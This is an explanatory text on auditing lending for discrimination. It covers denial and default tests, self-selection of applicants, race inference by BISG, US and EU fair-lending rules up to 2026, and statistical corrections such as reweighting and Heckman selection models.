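### Denials and defaults in the 1990s

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), most US mortgage lenders must report the applications they receive and what they decide. In the early 1990s these reports showed that lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. According to the Boston Fed (2020), lenders objected that the reports left out credit histories, debt burdens and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home.

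*Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992) collected data on applicants in the Boston area, including their credit histories and debts. Minority applicants had weaker credit histories and heavier debts, and adjusting for such differences cut the ratio of minority to white denial rates from 2.7 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. The remaining gap was about 8 percentage points. Critics complained of omitted variables and data errors, but Browne replied in *Mortgage Lending in Boston?* that race still affected an applicant's chances after adjusting for the concerns of some of the strongest critics.

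Even with better data, audits would face the problem that applicants partly choose the terms they ask for. For example, someone who fears a refusal may offer a bigger down payment. Yezer, Phillips and Trost (1994) simulated mortgage markets in which terms depend on the risk of rejection or default, and found that the usual statistical analysis of denials can indicate discrimination where none exists.

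The rival approach was Becker's test, which takes a lower default rate among minority borrowers than among similar white ones as a sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard. *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance* (Berkovec, Canner and colleagues, 1996) applied it to nearly 220,000 mortgages from 1987 to 1989 that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) had insured. The FHA mainly serves people with small down payments, who fall between those who qualify for an ordinary mortgage and those whom lenders reject. Prejudice at either boundary should lower the default rate among minority FHA borrowers, because banks that are too strict with minority applicants for ordinary mortgages send good borrowers to the FHA programme, and FHA lenders that are too strict with minority applicants turn away the riskiest.

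Black borrowers defaulted more often than others with similar recorded characteristics, and Berkovec and colleagues took this as evidence against substantial bias. But the test assumes that the two groups have similar unrecorded characteristics. The recorded variables include income, debts and cash at closing, but no credit score or record of missed payments. If Black FHA borrowers had weaker credit histories, as minority applicants did in Boston, they could have defaulted more often even if lenders had held them to a stricter standard.

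Ross (1996), in *Flaws in the Use of Loan Defaults To Test for Mortgage Lending*, argued that the test is biased against finding discrimination. Galster (1996), in *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination*, argued that loan performance gives no clear signal of it. Brueckner (1996), in *Default Rates and Mortgage Discrimination*, agreed with the critics that the results could not rule out discrimination, but noted that Berkovec and colleagues had acknowledged the same problems in their original paper. A higher average default rate also does not refute the Boston study. Ladd (1998), in *Evidence on Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, argued that it is irrelevant to whether lenders treat similar applicants differently, which is the legal question.

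Self-selection can distort the results of both tests. *The Role of FHA Data in the Lending Discrimination Discussion* warns that the default test can give false positives and false negatives, because people who expect discrimination may choose a different kind of loan. *Self-Selection and Tests for Bias and Risk in Mortgage Lending* finds that correcting for how people enter the applicant sample can substantially change the results of studies of denials and defaults.

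The earlier example of the loan officer who sees more than the file shows helps explain how. People with identical files again have default risks spread evenly from 0% to 20%, and the officer again approves members of group A whose risk is below 10%. This time everyone in group A applies, but some people in group B do not.

| | Denied | Default rate of the approved |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 5% |
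| Group B, safest stay away (risk below 4%), same standard | 62.5% | 7% |
| Group B, safest stay away, stricter standard (8%) | 75% | 6% |
| Group B, riskiest stay away (risk above 16%), stricter standard (8%) | 50% | 4% |

If the safest members of group B do not apply, a study of denials finds discrimination even when the officer applies the same standard to everyone. The default test misses discrimination in this case, because group B's borrowers default more often than group A's even when the officer is stricter with them. If the riskiest members of group B do not apply, the two groups' denial rates match even though the officer is stricter with group B, but the default test would detect the stricter standard.

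### Mortgage denials since 2018

Since 2018, HMDA records have included credit scores, debt-to-income ratios and loan-to-value ratios. The public can't see all of this data, but researchers in the Federal Reserve System can. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used the confidential records to repeat the Boston comparison on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019.

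Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before rounding. Most lenders first run an application through underwriting software from a government-backed mortgage institution, which recommends for or against approval without using race or neighbourhood. If lenders had followed every recommendation, the gap would still have been about 9 points. With the software's recommendation, credit score, debts, income, location and lender held constant, Black applicants were 2 points more likely to be denied than White applicants. The difference was 1.4 points for Asian applicants and 1 point for Hispanic applicants.

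Even the 2-point gap may not all be due to unequal treatment. Among applicants with the same recorded details, the software recommended against Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than White applicants. Since the software isn't given applicants' race, this difference must come from something missing from the HMDA records, such as applicants' cash reserves.

Bhutta and colleagues also compared the 100 largest lenders. The lenders strictest with White applicants had the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, while the most lenient had almost none. They infer that strict lenders set tougher standards on factors such as cash reserves, which fewer minority applicants can meet. This is plausible, and among lenders with repayment data, the stricter ones had fewer missed payments. But discrimination could also produce larger gaps at stricter lenders. If every lender were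 20% more likely to deny a Black applicant than a similar White one, a lender that denied 5% of White applicants would have a gap of 1 percentage point, and one that denied 15% would have a gap of 3 points.

These findings cover only people who completed an application and waited for a decision. If a lender discourages someone during a first conversation, HMDA data show no denial, and the measured gap may be too small. Bhutta and colleagues looked for this by comparing the numbers of formal applications and credit checks by mortgage lenders. Black borrowers had slightly more applications per credit check than White borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers slightly fewer. Lenders seemed to discourage people with low credit scores, but to a similar extent in each group.

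This is somewhat reassuring about lenders, but the credit checks came only from people who already had a mortgage. They did not include renters hoping to buy a first home, and Charles and Hurst found that Black renters were less likely to apply. The test also misses people who never contacted a lender.

### Defaults and repeat applicants

In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, a second group at the Philadelphia Fed (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) linked HMDA records to repayment data. They used 211.8 million applications from 2004 to 2023 and 39.3 million loans from 2004 to 2021. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell 90 days behind within two years. The credit scores in the table are medians and cover only 2018 onwards.

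| | Score of applicants | Score of borrowers | Borrowers who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 761 | 765 | 1.8% |
| White | 739 | 751 | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 707 | 717 | 5.5% |
| Black | 678 | 694 | 8.3% |

The gap in default rates between Black and White borrowers averaged 6 points, but it ranged from 2 to 13 points and widened sharply during the financial crisis and the pandemic.

The gap between Black and White median credit scores is 61 points among applicants and 57 among borrowers, so lenders' decisions narrow it only a little. Bakker and colleagues found a much larger drop, from 139 points among everyone with a credit file to 79 among recent mortgage borrowers. If the two studies are comparable, most of the narrowing takes place before anyone applies. But they use different scores and years, and lenders were unusually strict in the years Bakker and colleagues studied.

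Elzayn and colleagues wanted to know whether lenders hold the groups to different standards, which average default rates can't show. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. If most of group A is at 2% and most of group B is at 8%, group B's borrowers will default more often even though the standard is the same. It is better to compare default rates among people who only just qualified for a loan.

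To find such people, Elzayn and colleagues searched for pairs of nearly identical applications that probably came from one person. If one lender approved the applicant and another refused, they treated the applicant as borderline. They could check the matches using pairs with two approvals. Nobody can take out two first mortgages on the same home, so a pair that led to two loans must have come from different people. They estimate that over 92% of the matches were correct.

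Borderline Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than borderline White borrowers. A stricter standard for minority applicants would have produced the opposite result. Lenders may have been more lenient towards minority applicants, or they may have relied on models that underestimate Black applicants' risk, as Elzayn and colleagues' default model did when they left race out of it.

Among the same repeat applicants, Black applicants who got a loan and repaid it were 6 percentage points less likely than White ones to have had all their applications approved. Among those who defaulted, about 15% of each group had all their applications approved. So creditworthy Black borrowers had a harder time getting a loan, even though borderline Black borrowers were riskier than borderline White ones. Both can be true when groups differ in risk and lenders can't identify good borrowers perfectly.

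This comparison includes only people who applied at least twice and got a loan, so it leaves out anyone who gave up after one refusal. If good Black borrowers gave up more often than good White borrowers, the 6 points understate how much harder it was for good Black borrowers to get a mortgage.

Both Philadelphia Fed papers discard applications that people withdrew or never finished. This matters because Meehan and Park, who studied 37 million applications, found that Black borrowers were more likely than White borrowers to leave the process without a loan at all four points they examined. Black borrowers were 41% more likely to leave an application incomplete, 13% more likely to withdraw, 78% more likely to be denied and 25% more likely to turn down an approved loan.

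A study of denials alone would miss three of these four ways an application can end without a loan. It would also count people who turn down an approved loan as successes, though they have no loan and no repayment record.

The 78% figure comes from a logistic regression, so it probably refers to odds. If a White applicant had an 8% chance of denial, a similar Black applicant with 78% higher odds would have about a 13% chance. That 5-point difference is much larger than the 2 points in Bhutta and colleagues' study, perhaps because Meehan and Park presumably had only the public records, which omit credit scores. Some people also withdraw for good reasons, such as a better offer elsewhere, so not every exit is a failure to get credit.

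### Profits on online loans

Outside the mortgage market, lenders rarely let researchers see everything their models use. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a lender that did, a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically. The main data are 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, all of which the platform had funded.

Some audits have compared profits instead of approvals or defaults. A lender that prices accurately charges riskier people more, and the extra interest makes up for the extra defaults. Suppose a lender expects 10% of a group to repay nothing, and charges the group 20% on one-year loans. For each $1,000 it lends, it expects to get back 0.9 × $1,200 = $1,080, a return of 8%. If 11% repay nothing, it gets back $1,068, a return of 6.8%. An unusually low return therefore suggests that the lender underestimated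 the group's risk and charged too little, and an unusually high return suggests that it charged too much.

Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, while loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men returned 8.3%, and loans to women returned 9.1%. By this measure, Black borrowers paid less relative to their risk than other racial and ethnic groups, and men paid less than women, although Black borrowers and men defaulted more often.

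This platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. A cautious lender's willingness to accept lower returns from safer customers therefore can't explain the gaps.

The more likely cause is poor calibration. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same inputs, leaving out race and sex as the law requires. The substitute underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The interest rates the platform actually charged were consistent with this. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

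Adding race and sex to the substitute model fixed its calibration but barely improved its overall accuracy, raising the AUC from 0.665 to 0.667. Coots and colleagues estimate that using this second model would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points, raise the average interest rate for Black borrowers by 0.8 points, and raise the approval rate for women by 1.5 points. US law forbids such a model. A lender that ignores race and sex will therefore sometimes charge equally risky people different prices, and an auditor has to decide which kind of equality to check.

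The audit covers only the pricing of funded loans. Coots and colleagues point out that a platform could reject Black applicants at random and still pass if it priced the remaining loans correctly. The data also omit approved applicants who turned down their offers, who may have had better options. To test whether this omission affected the results, Coots and colleagues estimated returns as if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. The estimated gaps were much the same, although the estimate assumes that people who turned down loans would have repaid like similar people who took them.

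The platform earned less on its loans to Black borrowers. This finding holds regardless of who didn't apply, but differences in who applied could partly explain it. Coots and colleagues suggest that people with identical files may differ in whether relatives or friends can help them through a bad month. If Black adults with such help were more likely to borrow from family or a bank instead, those who came to the platform would be riskier than their files suggest. The same model might then be better calibrated for Black adults in general than for the platform's Black customers.

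### When the auditor has to infer race

The online platform inferred race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the usual method in the United States. BISG uses census data on a person's surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each race. Auditors often use these probabilities as weights, so an applicant with a 90% probability of being Black has a weight of 0.9 in the results for Black applicants and a total weight of 0.1 in the results for other races.

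Weighting tends to make groups look too similar. Suppose a lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B. Half of all applicants have names and addresses that imply a 90% chance of belonging to group A, and the other half a 90% chance of belonging to group B. These probabilities are accurate. The first half then has an approval rate of 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%, and the second half a rate of 62%. Weighting by the probabilities gives

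group A: 0.9 × 78% + 0.1 × 62% = 76.4%

group B: 0.1 × 78% + 0.9 × 62% = 63.6%.

The measured gap is 12.8 points instead of 20, because each group's figure includes some people from the other.

Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that errors in inferred race lowered the measured racial gap in small-business loan approvals by 43%. Coots and colleagues warn that the gaps they measured may be too small for the same reason. They got similar results when they assigned each borrower to the most likely race, but that method also misclassifies some people.

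An auditor can sometimes undo the mixing. In the example, the two halves differ by 16 points in approvals and by 80 points in their chance of belonging to group A, and dividing 16 by 0.8 gives the true gap of 20 points. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, develop this idea into a regression. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage applications from 2023, they measured Black applicants' approval rate as a percentage of White applicants'. The typical error in this figure fell from 10.6 percentage points with standard weighting to 2.2 with their method, which also adjusted the race probabilities for income. All three work at the company Stratyfy, so an independent test would be useful.

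The correction works only if, among people of the same race, names and addresses are unrelated to approval. Addresses often are related to it, because people in richer neighbourhoods are more likely to get loans whatever their race. Fisher and colleagues therefore also propose using surnames alone, although this makes the estimate less precise.

Self-selection creates a further problem, because BISG takes its probabilities from the census but the audit covers only applicants. If half the adults in a neighbourhood are Black but only a quarter of its applicants are, BISG will count too many applicants there as Black. The income adjustment in the Los Angeles test was meant to address this kind of mismatch. An auditor who corrects only the weighting could still get the gap wrong.

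### Comparing the applicant pool with the population

None of these lending audits compares its applicants with the people who could have applied. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) does something close to this in an audit of job matching at Barcelona Activa, a public agency whose staff use a commercial search platform to pick candidates for employers. The data contain about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022.

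Before examining outcomes, Galdón-Clavell used a Spanish government survey to compare the candidate pool with the city's labour force. Women made up 51.5% of the pool and 47.6% of the labour force, a fairly close match. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the labour force but were effectively absent from the pool. An audit that only compared success rates among candidates would have missed this absence, because a success rate can't be calculated for a group with no candidates.

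The audit can't show why older people are missing from the data. They may not have registered, staff or employers may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed their records. Galdón-Clavell argues that even removed records would be a finding, because nobody could then audit how the service treats older people.

The audit then followed candidates through the later stages. Women made up 49.8% of the people hired, which was not significantly different from their share of the pool. But for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, staff shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men. A check of hiring alone would have missed this difference. It isn't proof of discrimination, because the data don't include qualifications or work experience.

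A credit auditor could copy the design by counting people at each stage, from first enquiry to funded loan, and comparing the first stage with a household survey. The comparison should include savings as well as race, sex and age. In the original example of self-selection by assets, two groups of equal size produced 7,400 and 5,000 applicants. Comparing only group membership would show that group B made up 40% of applicants instead of 50%, but would give no information about default risk. If the auditor also compared assets, they would find that 90% of group B's applicants had them, against 50% of the whole group.

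The lender would need to ask applicants about savings in the same way as the survey does, and many lenders don't ask at all. The auditor would also need a suitable comparison group. Barcelona's labour force is a reasonable benchmark for a job service, because most people in it have or want a job. But most adults don't want a loan in a given year, so a group may be underrepresented among applicants only because fewer of its members want credit.

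Even if a lender's applicants closely matched the population in race, sex, age and savings, that wouldn't rule out selection bias, because they could still differ from the population in how many have a parent who would cover a missed payment.

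## Which population an audit should examine

Galdón-Clavell's audit compared a candidate pool with a city's labour force. A bank could object to a similar audit by arguing that the bank is responsible only for how it treats the people who apply. Whether that objection succeeds depends on what the auditor wants to claim, and partly on the law.

### The case for applicants

A bank makes decisions only about loan applicants, and it already has data on them. An auditor who wants to include people like Dana has to rely on other data, which may be poorer. Shira Mitchell and colleagues point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that some measures of past repayment count only loans from formal institutions, and that immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels. Under these measures, someone who has repaid three loans from relatives may appear to have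 no repayment history.

A gap in default risk between groups in the population may also reflect inequality that the bank did not cause. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, which remains even when the data accurately describe an unjust world. A perfect sample of all adults would remove sampling error from the measured gap, but not the differences in wealth behind it. Mitchell and colleagues add that societal bias may have no technical solution.

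Using the population's risk could even hurt the people an auditor hopes to protect. In the original example of self-selection by assets, group B's default risk is 12.5% in the population but only 6.5% among applicants. Suppose the bank sets a separate price for each group (US law forbids this, but it keeps the arithmetic simple) and defaulters repay nothing. To recover $1,000 per loan, the bank needs about $1,070 from each group B borrower who repays. If it used the population figure, it would charge them $1,143, which is $73 too much, while group A's borrowers would overpay by only $30.

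### The case for looking further

Suppose a bank advertises heavily in one district and not at all in another, where just as many people want loans. It gets 1,000 applications from the first and 100 from the second, and approves 80% of each. An audit of approval rates finds no disparity, although one district gets 800 loans and the other 80. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy fairness criteria among the people it scores even if the process that determines who gets scored is unfair.

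They also note that fairness measures treat the available decisions as fixed. If the bank offers only three-year loans, Dana may not apply because she could afford the payments on a five-year loan but not on a three-year one. An audit of whom the bank approves can't show that she would have applied for a five-year loan.

It is harder to hold a bank responsible for its reputation, or for people's fear of refusal. In Longhofer and Peters's model, prejudice at some banks changes who applies to the others. Ladeira found that people's beliefs about their own credit scores were the best predictor of discouragement, and those beliefs may have nothing to do with any particular bank. A group's absence from the applicant pool is therefore a reason to investigate the bank's marketing and branches, but it doesn't prove that the bank drove anyone away.

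Even an auditor who cares only about applicants has a reason to look beyond the current ones, because next year's applicants may differ from last year's. The bank described earlier knows each applicant's group but not their assets, and so correctly predicts default rates of 5.4% for group A and 6.5% for group B among its current applicants. If an advertising campaign then raised the share of people without assets who apply from 10% to 50%, group A's applicants would default at 6.8% and group B's at 10.4%. The model would underestimate risk in both groups, but by much more in group B, and the gap among applicants would grow from 1.1 points to 3.5 although nobody's ability to repay had changed.

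US regulators already expect some lenders to watch for this. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders that use age in a credit score to check periodically that the score still works. The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), suggests, as one method, comparing recent applicants with those on whom the lender validated the score. This would detect the change after the campaign, but a lender that wanted to know beforehand would need data on people who had not yet applied.

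### What each position means for an audit report

Even if a bank should answer only for its applicants, a report on them can be misleading. The report should cover everyone who applied, including people who were rejected or gave up halfway, and label its figures accordingly, for example "among people who applied to this bank in 2025". It should not describe one group as riskier than another in general.

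If an audit looks beyond applicants, its report has to name the wider population, specify the loan, and state where the figures for non-applicants come from and which of them are guesses. It should also distinguish the gap in that population from the bank's own decisions, so that readers don't blame the bank for the whole gap or excuse unequal treatment of applicants because a gap exists elsewhere.

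| Claim in the report | People the data must cover |
|---|---|
| The bank treats similar applicants alike | Everyone who applied, whatever the result |
| The model will stay accurate after a marketing campaign | The people the campaign is likely to bring in |
| The bank's marketing does not keep a group away | People in its market who want this kind of loan |
| Group B has a higher default risk than group A | All of both groups, or whichever part the report names |

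Many audits will need to examine more than one population. A bank could reasonably publish a full audit of its applicants every year and study the wider market less often, for example before it enters a new area or changes its advertising.

### Applicants and prospective applicants in US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination against an applicant, defined as a person who applies to a creditor for credit. On its own, this would let a lender avoid the law by stopping people from applying. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives the example of a sign offering credit only to applicants under 65. In 1975 the Federal Reserve, which wrote the Act's rules at the time, addressed this by banning lenders from discouraging prospective applicants. The term covers anyone who may ask for credit in the future, including people who have not yet applied.

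The CFPB tested the ban on discouragement in court when it sued Townstone Financial, a Chicago mortgage lender, in 2020. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's case summary, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Townstone Financial, Inc*, the agency alleged that the company had discouraged Black applicants through statements on a radio show that served as advertising. A federal court dismissed the case in February 2023. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Seventh Circuit Reverses District Court Decision Expands ECOA to Include Prospective Applicants* (2024) reports that the court observed that the Act uses the word "applicant" 26 times and does not discuss conduct before an application. The Seventh Circuit appeals court reversed the decision on July 11, 2024, and held that the ban is consistent with the Act.

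The ban applies to discouragement because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age. Lack of savings is not one of these, so a lender may tell Dana that she needs $2,000 in the bank.

Until July 2026, Regulation B also allowed challenges to such a requirement based on disparate impact. A neutral requirement could be illegal if it excluded a disproportionate number of people from a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that a less exclusionary policy could not meet as well. The measured disparity can depend heavily on the reference population. In the original example, approving only people with assets produced an approval gap of 7 points among applicants but 30 points in the population.

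The US Supreme Court considered which population to examine in a 1977 employment case, *Dothard v. Rawlinson*. Alabama had set a minimum height and weight for prison guards, and the Court accepted national figures on men's and women's heights and weights as evidence. It reasoned that the applicants might not represent everyone who could have applied, because people who knew they were too small might not have tried.

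### Redlining reviews

Redlining is a lender's avoidance of a neighbourhood because of its residents' race or another protected characteristic. Regulators look for it by comparing the number of applications a lender receives from different neighbourhoods with the numbers at similar lenders. Suppose a bank gets 5,000 mortgage applications a year in a city, and 4% of them come from neighbourhoods where most residents are Black or Hispanic. If the figure at similar lenders is 12%, the bank receives 200 such applications but would receive 600 at its peers' rate. Reviewers would then look at where the bank has branches and where it advertises.

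Unlike an audit of approvals, such a review covers people missing from the bank's applicant pool. But it compares the bank's applicants with other lenders' applicants, who also chose to apply. If a quarter of the people who want a mortgage live in those neighbourhoods, but fear of refusal keeps many of them away from every lender, a bank that gets 12% of its applications from there will look normal. A review also counts applications without measuring default risk, so the bank's 400 missing applicants could be safer or riskier than the ones it has.

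### The federal retreat since 2025

The April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B that November, received about 64,500 comments, and published them unchanged as a final rule on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

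Under Regulation B, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act now does not support disparate-impact claims. A lender still breaks the law if it adopts a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or harm a group. The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination laws. Critics point out that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed judging lenders by the effects of their practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

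The rule also narrows the ban on discouragement to words and images directed at applicants or prospective applicants. A lender violates the ban only if it knows or should know that a statement would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. Decisions about where to open branches or advertise no longer count as discouragement, and encouraging one group to apply does not count as discouraging others. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a web page about the regulation, describes the new focus as statements of intent to discriminate. That description is narrower than the rule, because a lender that should know how a statement will sound can violate the ban without intending to discriminate.

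The CFPB concedes that its rule may lead some people not to apply for credit, and that older, minority and low-income customers rely more on branches. It expects some benefit from letting lenders aim encouragement at any group. But the rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special-purpose credit programmes, which exist to reach people who would otherwise not get credit. Lenders may therefore be freer to advertise to an underserved group but have less to offer it.

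These changes could make audits of applicants less informative. One commenter warned that a lender that wants to discriminate has a reason to keep people from applying, because mortgage records show no denial for someone who never applied. The CFPB says that the rule does not permit redlining and that intentional discrimination remains illegal. But it left the courts to decide whether a lender's shortage of applications compared with its peers is enough to support a claim of intentional discrimination.

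Lenders also have less certainty about studying their own applicant pools. Some asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race or sex from proxies to check their compliance, but it declined to address this in the rule. The rule also removes a phrase about prospective applicants from the provision that protects lenders' internal tests from use against them in court. The CFPB calls this a technical correction, but state attorneys general fear that it will deter lenders from testing how they treat people who have not yet applied.

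Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group filed one on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the legal teams. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* identifies this case as the second.

Disparate-impact claims are also still possible outside Regulation B. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows them. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, although mortgage lenders have sued to block it, arguing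 that it pushes them towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). An audit that a bank no longer needs under federal credit rules may therefore still matter for its mortgages, or in particular states.

### European rules on representative data

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 10 requires the data used to develop a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative for its intended purpose, including for the people the lender intends to use it on. For a loan-approval model, those people are the applicants, including those the lender will reject. Data on past borrowers is therefore a doubtful basis for such a model unless the lender shows that rejected applicants are similar or corrects for the difference.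 The Act doesn't clearly require data on people who will never apply. But if a lender uses the model to choose who gets preapproved offers, the intended population includes everyone the model scores.

The Act also requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. A credit model does this when its refusals determine whose repayment the bank will observe. Chhun and colleagues argue that although the duty refers to data, a provider can meet it only by examining the model's outputs or the decisions based on them, because the harms come from using the system.

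Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties apply to credit scoring from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so lenders need to check the date in the current version of the law. Technical standards clarifying the requirements are also behind schedule, and Chhun and colleagues expect them to be too general to settle questions specific to finance.

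EU banking rules set a different test for the data behind statistical models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. The data must represent the bank's "actual obligors or exposures", meaning the people who owe it money and the loans it has made. This suits a rule meant to keep banks solvent, since a bank can't lose money on a loan it refused. The bank in the earlier example funded 600 of its 1,000 applicants, and 5% of those it funded defaulted. That is the right rate for calculating the capital behind its existing loans. But to decide on the next 1,000 applicants, the bank needs a model that also works for people like those it refused, and the default rate for the whole pool is 11%. Data that meet the banking requirement could therefore fail the AI Act's requirement.

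European privacy law complicates any comparison with the wider population. A bank can process age and sex as ordinary personal data, but the law generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, with narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. An auditor may therefore be able to check easily whether women are missing from an applicant pool but have no direct way to check whether an ethnic minority is missing.

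Chhun and colleagues contrast the EU's AI Act, which emphasises the harm of wrongly refusing someone a loan, with EU consumer-credit law, which treats an unaffordable loan as the main danger. Both can apply to the same model. An auditor can start looking for unaffordable loans by counting defaults among the bank's borrowers, but finding wrongful exclusion requires knowing which of the people without a loan would have repaid one.

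## Corrections that give a single estimate

An auditor can estimate how people without a loan would have repaid one by giving extra weight to the applicants who most resemble them, modeling who applies or who gets approved, or filling in the missing outcomes with predictions. Each approach gives a single figure for the gap in default risk and relies on an assumption about people whose repayment nobody has seen.

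### Reweighting applicants to match the population

In the original example of self-selection by assets, the true default risks are 8% in group A and 12.5% in group B, but applicants default at rates of 5.4% and 6.5%. Suppose the bank funds every applicant and records their assets, and a household survey shows what share of each group has assets. Within each group, the auditor weights applicants with and without assets by their share of the population divided by their share of applicants.

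| | Share of group | Share of group's applicants | Weight | Default rate of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with assets | 80% | 97.3% | 0.82 | 5% |
| Group A, without assets | 20% | 2.7% | 7.4 | 20% |
| Group B, with assets | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 5% |
| Group B, without assets | 50% | 10% | 5 | 20% |

Group B's 4,500 applicants with assets now count as 2,500 people, of whom 125 default. Its 500 applicants without assets also count as 2,500 people, of whom 500 default. The weighted default risk is 625 / 5,000 = 12.5%. The same steps give 8% for group A, so the auditor recovers the true gap of 4.5 percentage points.

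This weighting works if people in the same group with the same recorded details have the same default risk whether or not they apply. The example makes that true by design. In a real market, people without savings who apply may have steadier jobs than those who don't, and weighting by assets would then still understate the risk of the non-applicants.

If the bank doesn't record assets, all applicants in a group get the same weight and the measured gap stays at 1.1 points. Weighting by something related to assets helps only partly. Suppose the bank records income, and 80% of people with assets have a high income, compared with 20% of people without. Weighting by income then gives default risks of about 5.6% and 7.5%, a gap of about 2 points, which is less than half the true gap.

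Weighting also fails if nobody without assets in group B applies, because there is no one to give the extra weight to. The bank's own decisions can cause the same problem. If it approves only people with a predicted risk below 10%, as in the earlier example, it lends to nobody without assets, and its repayment records contain only people with assets, who default at a rate of 5%.

An auditor can use weights to correct for self-selection, approval selection or both. To correct for approval selection alone, the auditor weights borrowers to match all applicants, which requires only the bank's own files. To correct for both, the auditor weights borrowers to match the population, and these weights can become very large. Suppose the bank funds one in 20 of the applicants without assets. Of the 5,000 people in group B without assets, 500 apply and 25 get a loan, so each of those borrowers represents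 200 people. One more default among them would raise the estimated risk for group B as a whole by 2 percentage points.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found this problem in 9,780 consumer-credit applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. It accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so a few accepted applicants must represent many rejected ones. The largest weight was 307, and the weighted data carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted applications. Dropping the new customers reduced the largest weight to 50, but the bank knows least about new customers.

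### Modelling who applies

Weights can't correct for anything missing from the records. In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a method that can, although it needs stronger assumptions. It has two equations, one for who appears in the data and one for the outcome. For the decision to apply for a loan, they are

a person applies if *aZ* + *u* > 0

*Y* = *bX* + *e*, which the auditor sees only for people who apply.

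*Z* stands for the recorded details that affect applying, *X* for those that affect repayment, and *Y* for a measure of repayment trouble. Everything unrecorded goes into *u* and *e*. If savings are missing from the file, people without them tend to have a low *u*, because they are less likely to apply, and a high *e*, because they are more likely to miss payments. Heckman's method assumes that *u* and *e* follow bell curves and estimates how strongly they are linked. Among applicants, the average outcome is then

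*bX* + *c* × λ,

where *c* reflects the link between *u* and *e*, and λ depends on how likely the person was to apply. For someone with a 90% chance of applying, λ is 0.20. At 50% it is 0.80, and at 10% it is 1.75.

The auditor first uses data on applicants and non-applicants to estimate everyone's chance of applying, then uses those estimates to calculate λ. Next, the auditor fits the second equation to the applicants, with λ as an extra variable. The *bX* part then estimates everyone's risk, including that of people who didn't apply. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, statisticians often use a related model, the bivariate probit, which estimates both equations together.

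A simplified example shows where the correction comes from. Two towns have residents with identical files, but only one has a bank branch. In the town with the branch, 90% of people apply and the applicants default at 11%. In the other town, 50% apply and the applicants default at 8%. The applicants look safer where fewer people apply, which suggests that the riskier people are the first to stay away. Treating the default rate as *Y*, the auditor gets

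*c* = (8 − 11) / (0.80 − 0.20) = −5 points,

and the risk of everyone in either town is 11 + 5 × 0.20 = 12%.

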